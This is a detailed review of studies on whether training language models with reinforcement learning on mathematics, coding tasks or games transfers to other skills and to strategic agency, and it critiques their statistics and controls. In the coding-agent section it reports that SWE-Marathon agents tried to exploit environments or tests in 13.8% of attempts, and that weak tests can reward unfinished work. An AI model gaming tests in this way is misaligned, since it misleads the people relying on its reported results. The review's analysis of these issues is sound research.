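Some of these losses look more like changes in response style than losses of ability. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so blind guessing would score about half. A model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped answering in a form that the scoring program can read. Huan and colleagues also asked the models for a resignation email and counted the tokens in each reply that the base model would have ranked differently. The reply from the copy trained with reinforcement learning had 14. The reply from the copy trained to imitate long solutions had 158, many of them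 words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suit a hard calculation but are out of place in a resignation email.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was fifty times as high in the imitation runs as in the reinforcement-learning run, and this could account for some of the difference. The ICML 2026 version of the study, also called *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself. It finds that this works whether the training signal comes from a reward or from supervised learning. A model's own answers are close to its usual way of writing, so learning from them changes its other behavior less.

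Imitation may also work better with longer training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that when models imitate long solutions, their scores in other subjects fall at first, then recover and improve as training continues. One and a half passes through the data may have been too few for the scores to recover.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarised their results with a Transferability Index, which compares a model's gains elsewhere with its gains in mathematics. It starts from the relative gain on each test:

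relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

The index for a group of tests is then:

index = 100 × average relative gain in the group / average relative gain in mathematics

Any value above zero counts as positive transfer, and 100 would mean that the model gained as much elsewhere, in relative terms, as it did in mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning copy, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, with an average of 1.76. These are its gains on the four tests that Huan and colleagues class as other reasoning:

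| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.6 | 57.7 | 0.35 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 0.37 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 5.11 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 0.07 |
| Average | | | 1.48 |

The index is 100 × 1.48/1.76, or about 84, but nearly all of this apparently very strong transfer comes from the planning test, ACPBench. Without it, the average relative gain is 0.26 and the index drops to about 15.

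The same calculation for all three copies gives some odd results:

| Index for other reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long solutions | Imitation, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ACPBench | 84 | 86 | 742 |
| Without ACPBench | 15 | −1 | −25 |

The copy with an index of 742 learned the least mathematics. Its average relative gain in mathematics was only 0.18, and dividing by such a small number makes any gain elsewhere look very large.

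The 2025 preprint lists an index of 79.6 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 68.6 for the copy trained to imitate long solutions. Recalculating from the scores in its table gives 84 and 86, which puts imitation slightly ahead instead. The same formula does reproduce the 742. The 68.6 may be a copying slip, since it is also the imitation copy's ACPBench score. The preprint also lists an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning copy on the four other reasoning tests, but the scores average 51.0. On that plain average, reinforcement learning still leads by 51.0 to 45.3.

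Relative gains also exaggerate improvement on any test where the starting score was low, including the AIME. In percentage points, the reinforcement-learning copy gained an average of 26.2 in mathematics and 9.5 across science, programming and medicine, so about 36% of the gain carried over. That is a fair amount of transfer, and the figure of 15 probably understates it. The gains outside mathematics were very uneven, at 15 points in science, 11 in programming and fewer than 3 in medicine.

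The index for the last four tests has a similar weakness. It is 29 for the reinforcement-learning copy, but only about 5 without CoQA, a test on which the base model scored just 10%.

Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for a wider set of models. All nine models trained by imitation had a negative index on the tests that need little reasoning, but eight had a positive index for other reasoning. Three Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning with the same recipe, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, had indices of 94, 10 and 60 for other reasoning. The ability to transfer probably doesn't fall and then rise with size like this, so the index may mostly reflect where each model started.

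### A planning score below chance

ACPBench is the most relevant benchmark here because it tests planning, one of the five parts of strategic agency. Each question describes a situation in one of 13 planning domains and asks, for instance, which of four actions is possible next. One model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training on mathematics, which, on its face, suggests that the training improved its planning.

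Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25%. Poor planning alone can hardly explain a score of 10.7%. A model guessing at random would score that low if it gave its answer in the required form only 43% of the time. The base model had never learned to answer questions in a set format, so it may well have kept generating text or stopped without naming an option.

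The imitation copies support this reading. The one that imitated short solutions improved by less than five points in mathematics, but its planning score rose to 69.3%, the highest of the three. If learning mathematics had taught the models to plan, the copy that learned the least mathematics should not have scored highest in planning. All three copies practised giving a definite final answer, which may be most of what the base model lacked.

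The trained models do seem able to answer planning questions, since 65% is far above chance, but it is not known how many of these questions the base model could already answer. Showing the base model a few solved examples first, or comparing the probabilities it gives to the four options, would give a fairer starting score. Until someone does this, the 55-point rise is very weak evidence that training on mathematics improves planning.

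### Law, medicine and unfamiliar puzzles

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested whether reinforcement learning in some subjects improves a model's performance in others, such as law, finance and medicine. They first gave 16 tests to 18 open models that various developers had trained by reinforcement learning, and to the model each had started from. After the training, accuracy was on average 2.87 points higher in the subjects a model had trained on and 3.19 points lower in the others.

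The results behind the average varied widely. DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained only on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere. Another model, trained on programming, gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere. Two more models, one trained on mathematics and the other on both mathematics and programming, also scored lower elsewhere. The developers used different data and methods, so these comparisons cannot show what caused the differences.

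Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model themselves. Each copy got 40,000 problems in either mathematics, programming or subjects that depend on knowledge. Training on mathematics improved performance in programming, and vice versa, but the benefits of both faded in law, finance and medicine. The researchers' explanation is that mathematics and code have exact notation and steps that follow from one another, while a legal question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. The pattern held when they changed the training algorithm, doubled the length of training or used a different base model.

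The model they copied had only 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating solutions from DeepSeek's R1. The experiment therefore measures the effect of more mathematics on a small model that had already trained on plenty of it, and a model's first mathematics training could have a larger effect. Still, the result agrees with what Huan and colleagues found when they trained a larger model, which improved a lot in programming and hardly at all on medical exams.

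Training on knowledge-based subjects did not transfer well to other such subjects, but it helped with mathematics and code. Bassok and Holyoak found the reverse in students, who applied a method learned in algebra to physics but did not apply one learned in physics to algebra.

A different explanation comes from Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, who in 2025 assembled a dataset called Guru with 92,000 checkable problems in six domains. They trained models on one domain at a time or on mixtures, and found that the domains fall into two sets:

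| Gain readily from training in other domains | Need training of their own |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
| Programming | Simulation, such as predicting a program's output |
| Science | Questions about tables |

Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. A base model's pretraining data includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so later training in almost any subject can bring out those skills. The data includes far fewer logic puzzles of the kinds in Guru, so the model has to learn to solve them by training on them directly.

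Neither explanation accounts for both sets of results. Logic puzzles are at least as structured as programming, so on Hu and colleagues' view, training on mathematics should improve performance on them. Law and medicine fill much of the internet, so on Cheng and colleagues' view, performance in those fields should improve too. Perhaps training on mathematics improves a skill only if the skill is both familiar and similar in structure. If so, it might do little for strategic tasks such as playing a new board game, which has strict rules but is unfamiliar, or running a shop, which is familiar but has few strict rules.

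### Chat training as a control group

The studies described so far compare a model with itself before training, or compare one kind of mathematics training with another. None has an active control group like those in research on chess and music lessons. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Where and What to Reward?*, because they gave some copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary conversation.

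Each model started as a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base and was given 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model that predicts which replies people would prefer, without access to the right answer. Chat requests have no right answer, so only the reward model could score them.

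| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
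| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the MATH500 score by 8.2 points, and training on chat raised it by 7.6, a difference of three questions out of 500. Both kinds of training also raised the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by 24 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. These gains seem to come from reinforcement learning on almost anything, but a comparison of scores before and after mathematics training alone would have attributed them to mathematics.

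Mathematics had a small advantage on the hardest problems. On three years of the AIME, the score rose from 7.7% to 14.3% with mathematics prompts and a checker, and to 11.7% with chat. On GPQA, the graduate science test, the mathematics-trained copy made no gain, while Huan and colleagues' copy gained 15 points. Their model was larger and trained on nine times as many problems. GPQA also has only 198 questions, so a single score can easily be off by three or four points.

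Yin and colleagues checked whether the models had only learned to format their answers correctly, a check that the ACPBench result needs. They sorted the mistakes on MATH500 into faulty reasoning and correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer. With mathematics training, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of all answers, and formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. Better reasoning therefore accounts for 7.0 points of the 8.2-point improvement, and the proportion is similar for chat training.

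Training on conversation probably improved mathematics because a reward model that has learned what people prefer gives higher scores to correct and well-argued replies, so the chat-trained copy was indirectly taught some reasoning. Most of the gain in mathematics and code was in place after only 1,000 prompts. This is very little material from which to learn a subject, which suggests that the training mostly brought out what the base model could nearly do already.

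Training on mathematics improved conversation much less than training on chat did. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges whether a reply is better than another model's, the mathematics-trained copy won 29.9% of the time and the chat-trained copy 61.2%. Adding more checkable problems does not seem to close this gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, won 30.3% of the time.

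The base model won only 4.3% of the time, so training on mathematics brought a large improvement. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, mathematics training produced about 70% of the improvement that chat training did. Some of this improvement may again come from form, because a base model that has not learned to give a clear reply and stop will lose to almost any rival. Chat training also has a built-in advantage, since the reward model and the judge favor similar qualities. The chat-trained copy still led by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard when Yin and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, so longer or prettier replies do not fully explain its advantage.

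Like Hu and colleagues, they found that training on less structured material helped with mathematics and code more than training on mathematics helped with less structured material. Negotiating a contract or choosing a project has no answer key, so training against a checker on mathematics problems may leave out much of what those tasks need.

Developers can train a model on both mathematics and chat. A copy trained on equal parts of each, with the reward model scoring both, reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. As with the full R1 model, though, results from mixed training don't show what the mathematics contributed.

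### Planning, executing and verifying

A higher score in mathematics could come from better plans or from fewer slips in carrying them out, and only better plans would suggest a gain in strategic skill. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* by dividing problem solving into planning (choosing the steps), executing (doing each step correctly) and verifying (noticing mistakes). For example, a good plan for solving 9ˣ = 27 is to write both sides as powers of 3 and set the exponents equal. Someone who follows this plan but writes 27 as 3² has made a mistake in execution.

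Qin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics. They collected 64 answers to each test problem before and after training. A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini, listed the essential steps in the known solution and checked whether each answer contained them all. If an answer did, its plan counted as correct, and GPT-4.1-mini then looked for errors in the working.

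Even the smallest model usually had a valid plan before training. Training mainly improved execution, which had been much worse, especially in the smaller models. After training, the models made fewer elementary errors of fact and logic, such as giving a triangle six sides, but no fewer mistakes in more advanced mathematics.

Better execution can raise scores considerably without any change in planning. The problems took three or four steps on average. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 66% of four-step problems without an error, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 89%. Of the five parts of strategic agency, persistence over long tasks should benefit most from better execution.

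The study provides less evidence about planning than its headline result suggests. The models already planned most of these problems correctly, so they had little room to improve, and Qin and colleagues expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions. A plan in this study is also a short list of steps that someone could write in advance, which is more or less true of the planning questions in ACPBench too. None of the five studies measured play against an opponent, where a good plan has to change with what the opponent does.

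The training also had little effect on problems that the model could not solve at the start. Gains were largest on problems that it already solved about half the time. Its success rate rose by about 45 percentage points on training problems that it had solved in 40% of attempts. On new problems, the largest gain was about 35 points, for those with a starting success rate near 60%. The model still solved none of the test problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts before training. Qin and colleagues call this limit a "coverage wall" and attribute it to insufficient planning.

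Later work suggests that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yin and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, on 90 AIME problems. Training on mathematics raised it for every k up to 32, and so did training on chat. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the length of training matters. Early updates mostly reinforce choices that the model already favours and that already earn rewards. Once those choices are close to certain, they can be reinforced little further, and the updates can shift towards rare but better choices. In an earlier study of an artificial task, Qin and colleagues found that a model went beyond its original range if it could explore new actions and use them on problems with a similar structure.

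Their study did not measure verifying, but *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) covers part of it. It treats self-correction as two abilities, producing an answer and deciding whether to keep it, and finds that reinforcement learning improves the decision more. Models that learn by imitation often write something that looks like reflection and then repeat their original answer. A habit of catching one's own errors would be useful well beyond mathematics. On unfamiliar tasks, though, the models were limited mainly by their ability to produce a good answer, and better judgement about when to try again helps little if the next attempt is no better.

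## Agents trained on long coding tasks

The mathematics experiments trained models to answer a problem in a single response. A coding agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next command, often a hundred times or more. Each command can change the files the agent is working on.

A coding agent also has to decide when to stop. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the agent has only three tools: one runs commands, one edits text and one is called "finish". Leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the 20 very long software jobs in the benchmark *SWE-Marathon* (2026). They often failed because they checked their work badly, declared the job impossible or stopped too soon.

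### A reward that punishes breakage

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model that was already good at programming, on 1,700 tasks. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks like these, so they have a commercial interest in finding that the benefits carry over to other tasks.

In 1,000 of the tasks, the model had to make a change to a real software project. Hidden tests checked the new behavior, and other tests checked that existing features still worked. In the other 700, the model had to produce something in a working computer environment, and hidden checks inspected the final state. The model could read the specification but never saw a reference solution. The reward was:

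reward = gate × (checks of requested behavior passed / total checks of requested behavior)

The gate is 1 if every test of existing behavior passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has 12 checks of requested behavior and 100 tests of existing behavior. An attempt that passes 3 of the 12 checks and all 100 tests scores 1 × 3/12 = 0.25. An attempt that passes all 12 checks but fails one of the 100 tests scores 0 × 12/12 = 0.

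Partial credit also lets the model learn from hard tasks. With an all-or-nothing reward and a 10% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group would fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the model would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, training can still favor the attempts that came closest.

After one pass through the tasks, the model scored higher on all six benchmarks that Mehta and his co-authors tried. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

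| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in existing projects) | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE (adding new features) | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder command-line tasks) | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
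| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon (building complete systems) | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but the pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The pooled figure counts versions 3 and 4 of Terminal-Bench as one benchmark. All these intervals account for chance variation in the attempts and in the choice of tasks, but not for variation between training runs, because there was only one run.

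SWE-Marathon is the most interesting of the six because its jobs can last for hours, and the training included nothing that long. The model also worked through Claude Code, a set of tools and instructions it had not used in training. It solved 5 of 20 tasks after the training, up from 1 before. If the training had made no difference, a gap at least this large could still appear in about 9% of such comparisons. The result justifies a larger test of very long jobs, but it is not good evidence that the model became five times as good at them.

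### Four ways to leave a job unfinished

The original model usually failed by a small margin. Across its 83 failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behavior, and 84% of attempts broke nothing. Mehta and colleagues compared these and other failures with the trained model's successes on the same tasks and found four recurring mistakes.

The first was forgetting a requirement. One task listed 20 requirements for a feature in FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services. The original model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. Partial credit encourages this thoroughness because each forgotten requirement lowers the reward.

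The original model also tested too narrowly. In a task about functions with and without names, its code handled only functions without names, and its tests covered only those. The trained model tested the named example in the specification first, then many other forms. The real tests were hidden during training, so a model could catch its errors only by working out what the specification required.

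Another mistake was breaking something that already worked. When asked to stop parts of a website from shifting as its pages loaded, the original model succeeded partly by deleting two components it was supposed to keep. The trained model first noted what it had to keep. The gate directly favors this habit, because an attempt that breaks an existing feature gets no reward.

The original model relied on weak checks. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then tested its program on data based on the same assumption. The trained model chose an exact two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent test. In a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a decompressor but had no existing one to compare it with, so it first wrote a compressor to make test files. Training without reference solutions favors attempts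 in which the model produces its own evidence that its solution works.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training transferred "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of particular subjects, most of which the model already had. The near misses support this conclusion, because a small improvement in thoroughness could explain a gain as large as the one on DeepSWE. If a feature has 20 independent requirements, increasing the chance of meeting each one from 94.3% to 95.9% raises the share of features completed from about 31% to 43%. The trained model also took fewer steps on DeepSWE, with the median falling from 150 to 98.

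The four examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from tasks that the trained model newly solved. An attempt that passes every test must have met the tested requirements without breaking any tested feature, so this comparison was bound to make the trained model look thorough. The explanation based on the reward is also untested, because nobody trained a second copy without the gate or without partial credit. Most of the original model's failed attempts on DeepSWE had broken nothing anyway.

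### Office work and programming

Training and testing in this experiment both involved programming, so most of the transfer was between fairly similar tasks. An earlier Surge AI experiment looked at transfer between less similar tasks and in the opposite direction, from non-coding work to coding. In its post about the experiment, Surge AI imagines a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and comes back better at reviewing code.

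Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and scheduling (*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, 2026). None was a software-engineering task, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

Ritchie and colleagues also measured the model's habits across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which avoids looking only at successes:

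| Habit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Retrieved information that the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 416 | 112 |

Smaller changes are not always better, but running tests in twice as many attempts is a clear change in behavior. The trained model also seemed better at keeping track of its main goal while fixing a smaller problem. In one office task, every course in a student's timetable had to be at second-year level. The original model correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, then added it while trying to fix an overloaded semester. In a programming task, the original model wrote correct code, then undid part of it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

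The improvement on SWE-Bench Pro is unlikely to be luck. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed. Its net gain was about 42 tasks, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand comparisons. Ritchie and colleagues examined the 77 tasks in detail but not the 35, and those might have shown what the training made worse.

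It is less clear that practice at office work caused the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. It could have picked up good working habits from Kimi, which had probably learned some of them from code. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) list terminals and bash, a command language that programmers use, among the training categories. They also report that attempts with low scores could earn up to 0.40 just for using tools and ending normally, so the model may have become more willing to try.

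There was also no active control group, such as a copy of Qwen trained for as long on something else. That copy might have improved at programming too, since Yin and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

### From code to other kinds of agent work

Developers without Surge AI's commercial interest have tested whether training on code helps with other agent tasks, and their results conflict. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes training a coding agent in about 120,000 environments. The agent also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

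*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports the opposite. Reinforcement learning on only code and web search did not improve performance on three benchmarks of general tool use, one of which simulates customer service. Training on a wide range of artificial tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, improved all three. The two models may have differed in more than their training tasks, but the result shows that practice at coding does not reliably make a model a better general agent.

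Self-checking can also become harmful when it goes on too long. The final DeepSeek-V3.2 model often verified the same thing repeatedly until it reached its context limit, which lowered its scores on some tool-use tasks.

A more controlled study that didn't use coding tasks suggests why results vary. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one of four simulated environments and tested them in the other three. In preliminary experiments, scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as training went on. In later runs, models kept more of their ability in unfamiliar environments when the training environment gave them a lot of information to process and required long plans. Realism mattered less, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared models for a simulated science laboratory better than realistic household chores did.

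Adding irrelevant details to the training environment also helped, perhaps because the model had to learn what to ignore. Human learners seem to benefit from varied examples for the same reason. A large software project contains a lot of irrelevant material and requires long plans, so by this reasoning it should be a fairly good training environment.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reached a conclusion close to Surge AI's. Yao, Pang and colleagues argue that imitation teaches a model particular skills, such as using a certain command, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it how to combine them. Given one successful and one failed attempt, they could identify the successful one 74% of the time from general habits, such as exploring first and verifying results, but only about 55% of the time from the skills used. Guessing would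 be right 50% of the time.

This doesn't prove that good habits cause success, because an agent whose work is going well has something to verify, while one that is stuck tends to repeat itself. But Yao and colleagues also intervened by removing training environments with faulty tests and penalizing unproductive repetition, and their models gained more from fewer than 30% of the original environments. Weak tests appear to be common in this kind of training. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used another model to review their automatically generated tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. A model trained on such tasks can be rewarded for unfinished work.

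### Assigned goals and passive environments

Persistence over long tasks has the best support here of the five parts of strategic agency. It includes the self-checking that keeps small errors from ruining a long job. The model trained on office work also seemed to choose more sensible intermediate steps, which is some evidence of better planning. However, that evidence comes from selected successes, and nobody measured how many steps ahead the model could plan.

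These experiments barely test reasoning about other agents. A software project, however confusing, does not adapt to defeat the programmer. The simulated customers in one of the office-work tests do respond to the model, but they want its help. A habit of checking every requirement would be useful in a negotiation, but the model would still have to work out what the other side is likely to accept.

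The models also didn't have to judge which goals were worth pursuing. Ritchie and colleagues list "goal formation" among the abilities that improved, but they mean choosing the next step in an assigned task. Someone else had already decided that the feature was worth building and written down what would count as success. A business or a research group has to do both for itself.

The experiments also don't show what motivates the models. A model that works longer and checks more carefully may only have become better at doing what people ask. *SWE-Marathon* reports that in 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the tests instead of doing the task as intended, which is a reason to investigate further. But it doesn't give a comparable rate from before the agents' training, so the figure cannot show whether training on code made them more inclined to cheat.

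## Language models trained on games

Games give a model practice at anticipating an opponent, which coding tasks do not. They also let researchers test transfer in the opposite direction. If training on mathematics improves strategic play because the two share components, then training on games should improve performance in mathematics.

### Self-play on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three text games: noughts and crosses, a simple trading negotiation and Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker is played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and can then bet one more chip. The training included no mathematics problems.

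The model learned by self-play, playing against copies of itself. It received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its opponent improved along with it, so the games stayed difficult. Another version of the model, trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its gains in reasoning levelled off. It had probably learned that opponent's weaknesses.

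Self-play needs a correction because some roles are easier than others. In noughts and crosses, for instance, the player who moves first has an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the results for each role in each game, and subtract it:

advantage = result − average result for that role in that game

Suppose the first player averages +0.4 and the second player −0.4. Subtracting each role's average from the reward for a win gives the first player 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the second player 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A single average for both roles would always be zero, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the first player's easier win would earn the same as the second player's harder one. Without separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

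Training on the games raised the model's average on eight benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5. Six of the eight are in mathematics, and on one set of competition problems the score rose from 42.4 to 61.6. The training probably brought out abilities the base model already had, since Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, and a game with three cards can hardly teach competition mathematics. The gains are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that games and mathematics share components.

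Results from other models support the same conclusion. Two other base models gained 10.1 and 8.0 points, while two models that had already received further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Liu and colleagues also had no comparison group trained by reinforcement learning on something other than games. Training the same base model on ordinary chat has since improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did.

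### Unseen games and shared habits

Liu and colleagues also tested the model on games it had not practised. These are its win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percent:

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 | 19.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 | 66.1 |
| After self-play on the three games | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 71.8 |

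Self-play raised the base model's average by 53 points, but the instruction-tuned model in the middle row scored 47 points above the base model without self-play. In Pig Dice, players roll a die repeatedly and decide when to stop, so a player should win a fair share of games by luck alone. The base model won only 0.2%, probably because it failed to make legal moves. In noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, it did worse than a program that moved at random. The self-play model's lead of about 6 points over the instruction-tuned model is a better guide to what practice at games added, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

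To explain the gains in mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for three habits in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 mathematics solutions: separating cases, calculating expected value, and noticing patterns. For example, a Kuhn poker player who holds the jack and faces a bet can consider folding and calling separately. Folding loses one chip and calling loses two, because the jack never wins a showdown. Calculating the expected value of each choice gives the same answer. A player can also notice a pattern, such as an opponent who bets in every round.

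| Habit | Share of games, late in training | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases | 72% | 71% |
| Recognising a pattern | 35% | 45% |
| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |

These are plausible shared components, and it makes sense that expected value is less common in mathematics, where many problems involve no chance. But mathematicians often work through cases, and a model's pretraining data will include many such solutions. The 71% therefore doesn't show that the habit came from poker.

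In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen such habits directly. They had GPT-4 score the reasoning in each game, and gave more credit for winning by general methods, such as listing cases, than by rules of thumb like "King beats Queen". Their model's score on one year of the AIME rose from 10% to 20%, a difference of three questions out of 30. Some of this gain may come from GPT-4's guidance rather than the games.

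Their attempt to repeat the SPIRAL experiment with its original code is more informative. Liu and colleagues had reported a 19-point gain on a set of competition problems, but the repeated version scored 45% on them, below the base model's 50%. The drop is only two of the test's 40 questions, but the large gain did not reappear.

### Games compared with other reasoning data

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the best comparison between games and other training material. They used a language model to write 26 new two-player games, with the code that assigns rewards fixed in advance. A second model then programmed each game independently from its description, and they rejected any game where the two versions produced different outcomes. Adding the three SPIRAL games gave them 29 families of games.

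A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. For comparison, other copies of the smaller models imitated the same teacher on the same amount of non-game material. This consisted of logic, spatial puzzles and competition mathematics, with mathematics making up 43%. The figures are averages over 13 benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | Games | Advantage of games |
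|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | +3.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | +3.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | −5.8 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, training on games raised the average score by 17.0 points, and training on the other problems raised it by 15.3. Only 1.7 points, a tenth of the gain, can therefore be credited to the games themselves. The rest came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, regardless of the type of problem. Across the four models, the average advantage of games was 0.6 points.

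Li and colleagues then put the game-trained copy through self-play, which raised its average from 62.5 to 64.9. They did not give the other copy any reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether it would have gained as much. Games as such account for about a fifth of the total gain (4.1 of 19.4 points) if all of the extra 2.4 points came from playing games, and about a tenth if none of them did. The 2.4 may itself be an overestimate, since Li and colleagues appear to have reported the best checkpoint from each self-play run.

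Another copy was trained only on the teacher's moves, without the reasoning, and its average score fell from 45.5 to 28.8. Some drop was likely, because a model trained to answer without reasoning will tend to do the same on a mathematics test. But the result suggests that the useful part of the game data was the teacher's written reasoning.

Training on more families of games helped more than training on more recorded games. With the amount of play held constant, the average rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, the average rose steeply over the first 1,000 or so recorded games and then stayed flat. For transfer, adding games with new rules is therefore probably a better first step than adding more play of the same games.

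The type of game mattered too. Most of the new games' advantage over the original three was in mathematics, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 after training on the new games and 39.6 after training on the original ones. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games involve arithmetic. In one, each player's cards are added up and the sum is divided by a fixed number, and the player with the larger remainder wins. Thorndike would have expected games like this to improve mathematical performance because playing them involves mathematics.

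Games still have a practical advantage: they need no answer key, so a developer can produce as many as it likes. For three of these four models, training on games worked at least as well as training on problems with known answers.

### From mathematics to games

Experiments that train a model only on mathematics and then test it on games are rare. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, include one, with an untrained copy for comparison, although their main interest was in combining the two kinds of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics or on one of three games. In matrix games, the model chooses an action from a table of payoffs. In Who's the Spy, players describe a secret word and vote on who was given a different one. The scores are percentages:

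| Test | Untrained | Trained on mathematics | Trained on matrix games | Trained on noughts and crosses | Trained on Who's the Spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 55.6 |
| Matrix games | 40 | 39 | 64 | 57 | 43 |
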